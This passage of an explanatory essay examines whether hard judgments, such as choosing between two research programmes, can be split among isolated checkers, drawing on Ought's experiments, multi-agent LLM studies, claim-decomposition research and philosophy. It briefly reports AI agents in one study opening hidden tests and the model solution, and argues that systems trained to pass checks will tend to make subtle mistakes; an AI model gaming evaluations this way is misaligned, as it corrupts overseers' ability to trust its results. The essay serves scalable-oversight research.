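Three of the false positives involved ambiguous or figurative language. One was the false claim that a film featured "a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats", so someone who read only these lines could reasonably think the activists were teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and mentioned elsewhere that one of them had graduated from college. Ought estimated that in cases like this, a claim could look more than 60% likely given the quotation and less than 10% likely given the whole review. A 300-character quotation would sometimes have corrected the impression, but the relevant details were often scattered through the review.

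Mistakes by the experts contributed to eight of the twelve false negatives. For example, some experts wrote vague claims or unnecessarily specific subclaims. In six of the twelve, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One reviewer spent a paragraph on the daily humiliations of a character called Ruth, who gets stuck in traffic behind a smoke-belching truck and has a new book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. The paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable, but no single sentence gives much evidence of the film's quality.

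Some of this looks fixable. Ought proposed larger trees, rebuttals in the expert's own words and a second person to check each claim, but had not tried them. The funder's problem is harder in other ways. Ought's experts were employees who knew the purpose of the experiment and chose claims that suited a small tree. They had also read the whole text, and perhaps nobody has done that for A and B.

### The argument from ordinary organisations

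John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the relay's poor results were predictable, because anyone who has worked in a company of more than a dozen people has seen how badly people divide intellectual work. He presented this as a deliberately one-sided account of his intuitions and said his considered views were usually kinder.

Wentworth mainly criticised HCH, the imaginary tree of people passing questions down, which he called an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that real bureaucracies work badly largely because it is hard to coordinate people and to specify what one group should hand to another. HCH's defenders say that real bureaucracies suffer from office politics, whereas everyone in the tree would be trying to help. Wentworth answered that most real bureaucrats are also decent people who are trying to help.

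Wentworth also gave examples in which one person knows the goal and another has the expertise. He expected that a business owner and a lawyer would usually draft a worse contract together than a business owner who knows contract law would alone. He thought the same of a product designer who has to work through an engineer. Companies would profit from solving this problem, yet he knew of no good general solution. He accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide work well. But if a research field relies on splitting for everything, every subproblem has to be splittable, and one that isn't may be enough to ruin the result.

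Wentworth also cited the relay, but his account, which came from a participant, differs from Ought's. He remembered turns of about five minutes, though he wasn't sure, and they were ten. He had heard that progress mostly didn't accumulate, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Ought's write-up mentions no such person and describes players building on each other's work on Prize Strings and Empty Chairs. Wentworth was right about the messy notes and the time players lost catching up, but his conclusion that people "utterly failed" to split the problems goes well beyond what Ought found.

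One of several people who replied to him was fairly hopeful about splitting, but had predicted before anyone played the relay that ten-minute turns would slow work on a hard problem more than fiftyfold, so that it might take 1,500 players. If optimists and sceptics both expected a small group of novices to fail, the failure is weak evidence for either side. This seems right, but it also makes the optimists' view hard to test, since nobody can recruit a tree of workers as large as they have in mind. Wentworth added that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, so the optimists need a specific reason to expect very large trees to be different.

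Another reply was that companies plainly gain from dividing work. A commenter noted that start-ups' sale prices rise roughly in line with their number of employees. Wentworth suspected that success leads to hiring more than hiring leads to success, and pointed out that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also argued that 100 employees have 100 times as many working hours as one, but one of them may still do much of the thinking. The relevant question for splitting is whether a group can succeed when nobody does more than a small, simple part. An engineer who shared Wentworth's scepticism recalled teams of ten whose members constantly explained things to one another until they all understood much of the project. He expected such a project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

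The reply most relevant to AI is that copies of one worker would not behave like a bureaucracy. Economists usually explain firms' inefficiencies by assuming that the people in them want different things, but copies would want the same thing. Copies could also reuse a sophisticated way of cooperating everywhere once they had worked it out, whereas a company has to train each employee separately. Wentworth found this second advantage plausible and thought researchers should test it.

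Wentworth was less convinced that shared aims would help much, because people who want the same thing still have to find out what the others know. Early in the pandemic, one commenter's household spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection risk, although everyone trusted each other. The members then agreed to pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on, and the negotiations mostly stopped. Nobody needed the payment to stay honest, but it let each of them see how much their risks affected the others. Wentworth also feared that in a very large tree, persuasive messages would travel upwards whether or not they were true, even if everyone meant well.

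### AI workers with a supplied split

A developer can run many copies of one AI model with the same instructions, so experiments on AI workers can partly test the argument about shared aims. In a 2021 experiment, Jeffrey Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had a model summarise books by summarising short sections, then summarising the summaries. The split followed a fixed rule and required no insight into the book. People who had read the books rated about 5% of the summaries as highly as an average human-written one, but many summaries read like lists of events.

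Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took splitting much further. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). They gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model. Each call received the previous move, the current position of the disks and a simple strategy, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

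Several calls voted on every move. The system discarded overlong or badly formatted responses, which often came from confused reasoning, and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. If each response is right with probability *p*, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of *k* with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

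With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the chance of a wrong decision is about one in a billion if the errors are independent, which is low enough for a million moves. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake. One move needed 18 votes because several responses made the same error, mistaking the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

Voting on every step prevents the kind of failure seen with the 41 programmers, who passed on a faulty line that nobody had checked when it was written. But the puzzle suits splitting unusually well. A worker needs to know only the previous move and the position of the disks. Each move has one right answer, so the system can count votes by looking for exact matches. The researchers supplied the strategy and the definition of a step. Meyerson and colleagues say they deliberately tested execution and left aside the insight needed to plan a solution.

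Even a split supplied in advance can fail if a decision affects two pieces. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, gave teams of AI agents an eight-step calculation. Teams of two or four agents, each responsible for several consecutive steps, succeeded in nine runs out of ten. With eight agents and one step each, all ten runs failed, always at the boundary between the step that computed tax and the step that formatted the invoices. The tax agent's instructions were to pass on unrounded figures, and the formatting agent's were to round once at the end. The agents discussed rounding in every run but never settled it.

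Sixteen agents succeeded in every run of a sixteen-step calculation with one step each, so the number of pieces was not in itself the problem. Many agents in the main experiment opened the hidden tests and the model solution, so the success rates may be too high, but this does not easily explain the ten failures.

Destefanis and Aste also split a single program's specification into four parts and gave each part to a different agent. In teams of eight, the average agent had repeated contact with 5.5 of the 7 others, compared with 3 of 7 when the task was a chain of steps. The four agents who had no part of the specification sent 62% of the messages, since they had to ask the others for everything. When the parts depended on one another, the agents spent much of their effort putting the whole back together, which isolated checkers would not be able to do.

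*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents on tasks built from real software projects. Each agent adds one feature to the same program and sees only the description of its own feature, but the two can exchange messages. The researchers chose features that affected overlapping parts of the code and confirmed that they could work together. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the success rate of a single agent that wrote both features. Across all five models tested, working in pairs lowered success by 30% on average. Messages made the two sets of changes less likely to clash but did not raise the success rate. Agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises and misjudged what their partners were doing.

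These pairs were copies of one model working towards the same goal, so their failures support Wentworth's view that coordination is hard even without conflicting interests. But he had found a shared way of working to be a more plausible advantage of copies, and these agents had none beyond sending messages. Newer models may also coordinate better than those of 2025.

### AI workers that had to find the split

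In 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model write its own subquestions and answer each one separately, without seeing the original question. The model's final answers depended more on its written reasoning than they did with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but they were somewhat less accurate. A funder who wants to check the reasoning might reasonably accept that loss of accuracy.

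Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version of their system that finds its own splits. Some agents proposed ways to break a problem into two smaller ones, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on the smaller problems. They tested it only on multiplication, where it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This shows that a model can find a split as well as carry one out, but schoolchildren learn a standard way to split multiplication, and nobody has one for comparing research programmes. The researchers leave open whether some important problems have no good split, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

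*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single model with five kinds of team on questions that require connecting several facts. Each had the same total number of tokens, or fragments of text, for reasoning. In two of the team designs, a planner first split the question. The single model was best or statistically tied for best at every token limit except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, its accuracy averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions. Teams that worked through the planner's steps in order averaged 37.6%, and teams that worked on separate subtasks in parallel averaged 34.2%.

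Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything available to the single model, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the material they came from, so someone who reads all of *C* and uses it perfectly will do at least as well as someone who reads only *M*. The funder cannot read all of *C*, so the inequality does not show that splitting is a mistake for A and B. Tran and Kiela themselves expect teams to become competitive when the material is so long or noisy that a single model uses it badly.

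In the broadest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested single agents against four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, with the same tools and matched computing budgets. In one kind of team, the agents did not communicate and the system simply joined their outputs. The others had a coordinator, discussion among the agents, or both. The table gives the single agents' average success and the relative change for the best and worst kind of team.

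| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%, but results differed between financial analysis and Minecraft planning. Kim and colleagues rated the two as almost equally complex, so complexity alone cannot explain the difference. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed the effects on operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, each action changes what the player can do next. Asked to make a stone wall, a team might assign one agent to look up the recipe, another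 to check the inventory and a third to make the wall, although only the third job is necessary.

Teams also tended to help less when single agents already succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. The comparison tested models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stronger models have since replaced. Teams of current models would probably help less on the same tasks, though they might still help on harder ones.

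Gathering evidence about A and B resembles the financial tasks more than the Minecraft ones, because separate workers could look into costs, earlier results and competing research groups without waiting for one another. But the financial questions had known correct answers, and in the best-performing teams a coordinator saw all the findings before answering. The funder's independent checkers would have no known correct answers and no such coordinator.

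## Why a piece can be impossible to judge without the rest

Even a careful, well-informed checker can misjudge a piece of the recommendation to fund A when they see only that piece. They may not know what the words mean in context, or which other facts bear on the claim. The judgment may also require a skill that nobody has written down, or depend on the answer to another piece. An organiser can often explain the wording fairly easily, but it is harder to supply the relevant facts, the skill or the other answer.

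### What the words mean

Suppose the recommendation states that A's pilot study met its target, but the proposal describes two pilots, and the team lowered one of the targets halfway through. A checker who has only the sentence may open the wrong report, find that a pilot met a target, and approve the claim. Ought's judges made a similar mistake when a quotation about "rich kids" led them to think a film's activists were teenagers.

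Researchers who check AI-written text for errors usually split it into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and check them one at a time. Often they can't judge a statement without the rest of the text, though sometimes this is easy to fix. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a program that flags the sentence "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", because nobody can check it without knowing who "he" is, and replaces "He" with "Albert Einstein".

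A claim can name a person and still not make clear who it is about. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text that credits the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the checker sees only "Ann Jansson", evidence about someone else with that name can make the claim look true. Adding her birth date and club would identify her, but the checker would then have to confirm those details too, and few documents about her mention them. Gunjal and Durrett therefore require a rewritten claim to mean on its own what the original meant in its text. Among the rewrites that do, they prefer the one that the most documents could support.

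One test measured the effect of added context on 726 claims from AI-written biographies of people with ambiguous names. The automatic checker scored a point only if its verdict matched a human's and rested on evidence about the right person. Its accuracy was 68.7% on the bare atomic facts and about 73% to 76% after any of three methods had added context. Its accuracy was only 22.4% without context and 38.8% with the best method on claims that the evidence did not support, which are the ones a checker most needs to catch.

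Adding too much detail causes a different error. For example, one rewrite of a claim about an album's release date also described the album as a compilation. If the source confirms the date but doesn't mention that the album is a compilation, the checker will reject a correct date. In a separate test, Gunjal and Durrett found unnecessary additions in 1.7% of rewrites with cautious instructions and 9.6% with looser ones. They also read 25 rewrites from each method and found that their own method did best, but only about half of its rewrites were both unambiguous and free of unnecessary detail.

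*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tries to avoid the trade-off by keeping a core fact and its qualifiers together while marking errors in each separately. Its example is the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million, as of 2026 and excluding its overseas departments. A checker who sees the number without the qualifiers may reject it, and one who sees the whole sentence may reject all of it because the year is wrong. If the parts are labelled, the checker can reject only the year. The same labelling would suit a budget claim about A, such as "A costs $4 million at 2026 prices, excluding the instrument."

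This way of splitting beat two others on most measures, but on short claims with the evidence supplied, the same AI model did slightly better when it judged each claim whole. The main model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, was 86.2 with whole claims and 85.9 with split ones. A smaller model scored 87.6 with whole claims and 83.5 with split ones. Liu and colleagues point out that this test favours judging claims whole, because nobody has to search for evidence. The test therefore shows little about a funder who cannot read all the evidence.

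Another option is to make the pieces larger. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, varied how many facts a claim contained and found that one AI checker was most confident with a single fact and another with four. They then trained a program to keep splitting claims until they reached the size that suited the checker. On one of their two sets of claims, accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points for claims of two or four facts. On the other, the checker became more confident but hardly more accurate. The right size evidently depends on the checker as well as the text, and a checker's confidence is not a reliable guide to it.

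Larger pieces also preserve connections that separate checks lose. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) tests whether models can tell if a picture supports a statement. Judging the parts of a statement independently did worse than the other methods once a statement had two parts. But two other methods that used the parts did better than judging the statement whole when it had two or three parts.

Some sentences may be impossible to rewrite so that they can be understood on their own. The fact-checking instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) include "Cannot be decontextualized" as a possible result for such cases. A funder's organiser should probably give checkers the same option. Otherwise a checker who cannot tell which pilot a sentence refers to has to guess, and the organiser will count the guess as a verdict.

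### Which other facts matter

A checker can understand every word of a piece and still not know what bears on it. Suppose A's team looked for a predicted effect with an old detector and found nothing, and a checker must decide how far this counts against A's central theory. If the theory is right and the detector works, the team would have seen the effect. Otherwise it would have seen nothing. A checker who starts out 50% confident in the theory, and thinks the detector works with probability *q*, should now have confidence

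(1 − *q*) / (2 − *q*)

This is 9% if *q* is 0.9 and 41% if *q* is 0.3. The same result can therefore count strongly or only weakly against the theory, depending on a detector that the organiser may have assigned to someone else.

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that a hypothesis predicts an experiment's result only together with other assumptions, such as how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but logic alone doesn't show which. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended this from physics to beliefs in general in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), and philosophers call the combined view the Duhem–Quine thesis. Quine added that a person can keep any belief, whatever happens, by changing enough of the others.

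When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and supposed that an unknown planet was affecting its orbit. They found Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and some astronomers again looked for an unseen planet, but this time the theory was wrong. Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit in 1915. Someone who saw only the observations of Mercury could not have known whether to give up Newton's theory or the assumption that there was no unseen planet.

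The thesis implies that a piece such as "Does this result refute A's theory?" has no answer until someone fixes the background assumptions, but not that every assumption is equally open to doubt. Quine himself noted that an observation might lead us to revise only the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street. A checker who compares a quoted figure with the cited study relies on assumptions too, such as that the journal printed the right table, but seldom has reason to question them. An organiser can also state the assumptions in the piece and ask, "If the detector works, how strongly does this result count against the theory?" Another checker can then estimate how likely the detector is to work. This kind of split made probability estimates steadier in the experiments on individual judges, and it works as long as someone has noticed that the detector matters.

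In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor compared the way people settle on what to believe with the way scientists confirm theories. He argued that both are isotropic, meaning that the evidence for a claim can come from anywhere in what one already believes. A fact about botany could bear on astronomy if someone found the connection. Both are also Quinean, meaning that support for a claim depends on properties of the whole system of beliefs, such as its simplicity. Fodor contrasted this with perception, which is often closed to outside knowledge. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are the same length.

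If Fodor is right about isotropy, nobody can list in advance every fact a checker will need. For example, a shipping delay could decide whether A succeeds if the ship carries the only supply of a material A needs. But a fact that could matter usually won't matter much. People reach tolerable beliefs without searching everything they know, so they must use shortcuts, which a group could use too. A checker who can search widely and ask questions has a fair chance of finding the decisive fact, but one who is given a fixed set of evidence does not.

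The Quinean property causes a different difficulty. Suppose the case for A needs five separate excuses, each plausible, to explain away five awkward results, while the case for B needs only one excuse for all of its awkward results. Five isolated checkers might each accept one of A's excuses without seeing that A needed five. Someone has to assess the simplicity of the whole case, though they could do so from a list of the excuses without reading the underlying studies.

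Choosing the evidence for each piece makes a measurable difference. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, studied 399 complicated claims posted on Twitter during five breaking news events. They split these into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators judged each sub-claim and marked the sentences in news articles that supported their verdict. An AI model then judged the original claims from different combinations of this material. The table gives the model's F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

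| What the model received with the claim | F1 |
|---|---|
| All the evidence, unsplit | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims with only their matching evidence | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims and their correct verdicts, with all the evidence repeated | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims and their correct verdicts, with matching evidence | 0.627 |

Splitting raised the score by 0.06 when every sub-claim came with its own matching evidence and the correct verdict. With the evidence but not the verdicts, the model did slightly worse than with the unsplit claim. On a second dataset, where the researchers had no matching evidence or verdicts, adding the sub-claims and repeating all the evidence lowered the score by 0.07. On a third, the score did not clearly change.

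Nobody can give a funder's checkers the correct verdicts in advance. When Akhter and colleagues replaced the correct verdicts with the model's own, the average score was 0.596 with matching evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence, although scores varied considerably between runs. The result is encouraging for matching evidence, but annotators had found that evidence by reading the articles for each claim, and the corresponding material for A and B is more than the funder can read. The model that gave the final verdict also saw the original claim and all the sub-claims together, so the experiment did not test isolated checkers.

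An organiser could attach a summary of the rest of the case to every piece. The person judging A's failed experiment would then know that the detector was old. However, the writer of the summary has to guess what will matter to each checker, and a mistake in a shared summary reaches all of them. A stronger version of HCH uses pointers, which are more flexible. A message can refer to a worker who dealt with an earlier question, and the recipient can ask that worker for more information. This only helps a checker who suspects that something is missing.

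Both remedies make the checks somewhat less independent, because the checkers see parts of the case beyond their own. The organiser can limit this by sharing facts but not opinions. For example, the person judging the experiment needs to know the detector's age and test history, but not that a colleague thought the proposal was excellent.

### Skill that nobody can write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognize a familiar face among thousands but cannot say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he worked out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright. For a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of the cyclist's path should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it would not help anyone ride.

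Research depends on such skills too. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that he found nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone. The successful groups had all had contact with people who had already built one. Suppose A needs a comparable instrument. A checker could confirm that the proposal lists all the right components, while a specialist who has watched several such projects fail might feel sure from the plan that this team will fail too. The specialist may be right and yet unable to give a reason that could be checked as a separate piece.

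Tacit skill doesn't rule out splitting, because the organiser can give the specialist the piece about the instrument and accept an estimate without an explanation. It becomes a serious obstacle when the specialist can use it only by seeing the whole project, as people need to see a whole face to recognise it. Polanyi thought that close attention to parts could destroy a skilled performance, as when a pianist concentrates on individual fingers. He also thought that taking a text apart could lead to a deeper understanding once the reader returned to the whole. That fits Kahneman's finding that interviewers' intuitions were useful after they had scored the separate traits, but checkers who each see only one piece can't return to the whole.

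Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, argued against factored cognition using the example of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. In Shah's account, which Rafael Harth quotes in *Intuition*, people gave Ramanujan difficult problems and he answered at once. When they asked how, he said he had seen that the answer must be a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and got the answer. If solving a problem takes a flash of insight like this, it is hard to see what smaller questions could replace that insight.

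The objection is stronger against splitting the work than against splitting the check. In the best-known version of the Ramanujan story, a magazine puzzle describes a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1, and asks which house has numbers on either side that add up to the same total. The answer is house 204 in a street of 288. Finding it quickly may take Ramanujan's talent, but two people with no mathematical talent could separately confirm that the numbers from 1 to 203 and those from 205 to 288 each add up to 20,706. There is no such test for an expert's feeling that A is more promising than B.

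Harth replies that intuition is not a separate way of thinking. People catch balls and recall the answers to simple sums without seeing how their brains do it, and they don't usually call this intuition. On his view, they use the word when they cannot explain a result afterwards. If someone has a hunch that a theorem is true and then finds a proof, they stop citing the hunch, even though the process that produced it is still hidden. Ramanujan was unusual in how much his mind could do in one hidden step, but nearly all the steps of ordinary thinking are hidden too.

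Harth does not think this saves factored cognition. He uses another researcher's term, "primitives", for the tasks that a mind performs in one step, and nobody can split a primitive by inspecting it. People mostly acquire primitives through long experience, and a worker with an hour has little time for that. Shah gives a similar example in the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, where people who know no differential geometry try to solve the last problem in a textbook on the subject. Each person has ten minutes, which is too short to read the book. Harth accepts that starting with experts would help, but the group could not extend the experts' skills very far.

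He also points out that factored cognition always includes a mental step that nobody splits further. In debate it is the judge's verdict on the final statement, and in HCH it is each person's move from the helpers' answers to their own. The case for splitting therefore has to be that people perform the remaining intuitive steps reliably. This is easy to accept for a checker who compares two figures. For the specialist who doubts A's instrument, the organiser would want a record of earlier predictions about similar projects. Such a record would give the organiser a reason to trust the specialist's verdict without understanding it.

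### Answers that depend on one another

Even when a piece is clear and all its evidence is available, it may have no right answer until someone settles another piece. Suppose the funder of A can choose a cheap instrument or a precise one, and can fund the work for two years or five. The precise instrument takes most of two years to build. The table shows what each combination would be worth, on an arbitrary scale.

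| | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap instrument | 6 | 5 |
| Precise instrument | 2 | 10 |

One checker compares the instruments, assuming the work will last two years, and chooses the cheap one. Another compares the durations, assuming a precise instrument, and chooses five years. Both reason correctly, but the combined plan, five years with the cheap instrument, is worth 5, which is less than the best plan under either assumption.

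Telling the checkers what the recommendation proposes would prevent this mismatch, but not every mistake. If the AI system recommends the cheap instrument for two years, changing only the instrument would lower the value from 6 to 2, and changing only the duration would lower it to 5, so both checkers would approve. Someone has to consider changing both at once to find the plan worth 10.

The number of possible links grows faster than the number of pieces. With *n* pieces there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five pieces form 10 pairs, ten form 45 and a hundred form 4,950. Some problems appear only when three choices coincide, and ten pieces form 120 groups of three. Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the company's Gemini model has to satisfy perhaps 100 constraints, and that a change meant to improve one of them, such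 as safety, has unexpected effects on others.

Most pairs of pieces in a real decision have little to do with each other, but overlooking one link can be enough to make the whole fail. The eight AI agents failed at a single boundary between their pieces because they never settled where to round an invoice. In the Boeing 737 MAX, the overlooked link was between software, a sensor and pilots' reactions, and the failure was fatal.

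Combining pieces into larger ones lets one checker see some of the links between them. If an organiser divides ten pieces into two groups of five and gives each group to a different checker, each checker can see 10 pairs, which together make 20 of the 45 possible pairs. Neither checker can see the other 25, because the two pieces in each of those pairs are in different groups. Grouping therefore works well only if the strong links fall inside the groups.

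Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, argued in "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962) that the parts of a complex system can often be studied separately. He called a system nearly decomposable if the links within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example was a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions. If the temperature starts out uneven, the cubicles in each room soon reach about the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. In the short run, one can study each room almost as if the others didn't exist. In the long run, the other rooms matter, but mostly through their average temperatures.

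This partly justifies passing summaries. If two parts of a decision affect each other only through a few overall quantities, such as A's total cost and completion date, a checker needs only those quantities, not the details behind them. How weak the remaining links must be depends on how close the decision is. Suppose two checkers score the two groups of five pieces separately, and A leads B by 3 points. If each of the 25 links between the groups could change A's lead by at most 0.1 points, the total change would be at most 2.5 points, and A would stay ahead. If each could change it by 0.2, they could reverse the result, but only if nearly all of them counted against A.

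Simon expected near-decomposability in nature because complex systems evolve faster if they can form from stable parts. He illustrated this with two watchmakers, one who builds from finished subassemblies and loses little work when interrupted, and another who has to put together a thousand parts in one go and starts again after every interruption. But nothing comparable has shaped the considerations for and against a research programme. Simon also acknowledged that complex systems without this structure might largely escape our observation and understanding, in which case the familiar examples would make near-decomposability seem more common than it is.

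For A and B, an organiser could sensibly put the instrument, the schedule and the staff in one large piece, and the work of competing groups and the funder's aims in another. A single fact could still link them. If a competing group already knows how to build the instrument, A is more likely to succeed, because its team can ask for help, but it is also less valuable, because the other group may get the result first. An organiser who knows about that group can tell both checkers, but one who doesn't has no reason to connect the two pieces.

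## How errors build up when verdicts on the pieces are combined

Even if an organiser has found the right pieces of the case for A, and every checker has what they need to judge their own piece, the checkers will make some mistakes. Whether their verdicts can settle the whole case depends on the number of pieces, the rule for combining verdicts, and most of all whether the mistakes tend to happen together.

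### Small errors in a long argument

Suppose an argument has 20 steps, all true and all necessary, and checkers approve a true step 95% of the time. The argument fails if they reject any step. If their errors are independent, it passes with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the checkers would reject almost two-thirds of such arguments. To pass 95% of them, the checkers would need an error rate of about 0.26% per step, or one mistake in roughly 390 steps.

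*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small fragment of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The fragment concerns whether an AI system could help people carry out cyberattacks. It has only seven components, but 95% confidence in its conclusion requires 99.3% confidence in each. The paper gets this figure both by multiplying the confidences and by adding up the doubts. Adding the doubts is more cautious, because the chance that at least one component is wrong can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the components are related. A drawback of both methods is that a developer who spells out more of the assumptions behind a safety case gets a lower score than one who leaves them unstated.

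The 36% figure makes checking look worse than it is, because it covers only sound arguments. If one of the 20 steps is false and checkers catch false steps 95% of the time, the argument passes only 1.9% of the time. A sound argument is then 19 times as likely to pass as one with a single false step. Developers who wanted a training signal could accept losing many sound arguments and train on those that passed. But if the false step is subtle and checkers miss it half the time, the sound argument is only 1.9 times as likely to pass. A system trained to pass the checks will tend to make subtle mistakes.

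Giving each step to several checkers helps a great deal if their errors are independent. With a majority vote of three checkers per step, 86% of sound 20-step arguments pass. With five per step, 98% pass, but that takes 100 checks per argument, which may be affordable if AI models do the checking.

### What each combination rule lets through

A weakest-link rule rejects an argument when any piece fails. An organiser could instead average the scores of the pieces, or accept a recommendation when a majority of its pieces pass. Suppose A is worth funding only if five claims are all true, and each checker is right 95% of the time. Suppose also that the averaging rule counts a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and requires an average of at least 0.8.

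| Rule | Recommendations accepted when all five claims are true | Recommendations accepted when one claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 77% | 4% |
| Average of at least 0.8 | 98% | 82% |
| Majority of pieces | 99.9% | 99% |

Averaging and majority voting rarely reject a good recommendation, but they accept most recommendations that have one fatal flaw, even when a checker finds it. If four checkers approve and the fifth reports that nobody can build A's instrument, the average approval is still 0.8.

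The weakest-link rule works badly when some of the pieces are not necessary. A high cost counts against A, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it, so a weighted sum suits these two pieces better, though choosing the weights is a separate problem. Majority voting works best when several people answer the same question. The funder might sensibly use all three rules. A majority of checkers would settle each piece, an invented figure would disqualify the recommendation, and a weighted sum would combine the considerations that can offset one another.

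If checkers give probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts, the weakest-link rule can also accept too many arguments. If it accepts any argument whose weakest step is at least 90% likely to be true, then an argument with 20 steps at exactly 90% would pass. But if the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 12%. Ought used a rule like this for its film reviews, where the small trees limited the error.

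Philosophers call this difficulty the preface paradox. In the preface to a 1952 mathematics book, Raymond Wilder apologised for the errors in the text. The logician David Makinson pointed out in 1965 that Wilder had good reason to believe each statement in the book, but also to believe that they were not all true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, a 1982 reprint came with three pages of corrections.

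The paradox arises from the principle of agglomeration, which holds that someone who rationally believes *p* and rationally believes *q* also rationally believes "*p* and *q*". Henry Kyburg had already challenged the principle in 1961 with a lottery of 100 tickets and one winner. Someone who believes whatever is at least 99% likely will believe of each ticket that it will lose. By agglomeration, they must then believe that every ticket will lose, although they know that one will win. Kyburg gave up agglomeration and accepted that a reasonable person can hold beliefs that cannot all be true. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), Makinson called joining uncertain conclusions unreliable but partly rehabilitated it as a "lossy" rule. The 20-step argument is lossy in that it loses a little certainty at every step.

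If a recommendation contains 300 claims and each is 99% likely to be true, three will be false on average. A textbook with three pages of corrections is still useful, because most of the errors don't affect the rest of the book. The funder should likewise ask whether the expected errors could change the choice between A and B, and that depends on which claims support the choice.

### When majorities accept the premises and reject the conclusion

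Another difficulty arises when several people judge every piece and disagree. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses an example from legal scholarship. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
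| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, every judge reasons correctly, but a majority accepts each of the two premises while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant therefore loses if the court votes on the premises and wins if it votes on the conclusion.

This can happen even when the group is unanimous about the overall verdict. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the plan, although each claim has a two-to-one majority.

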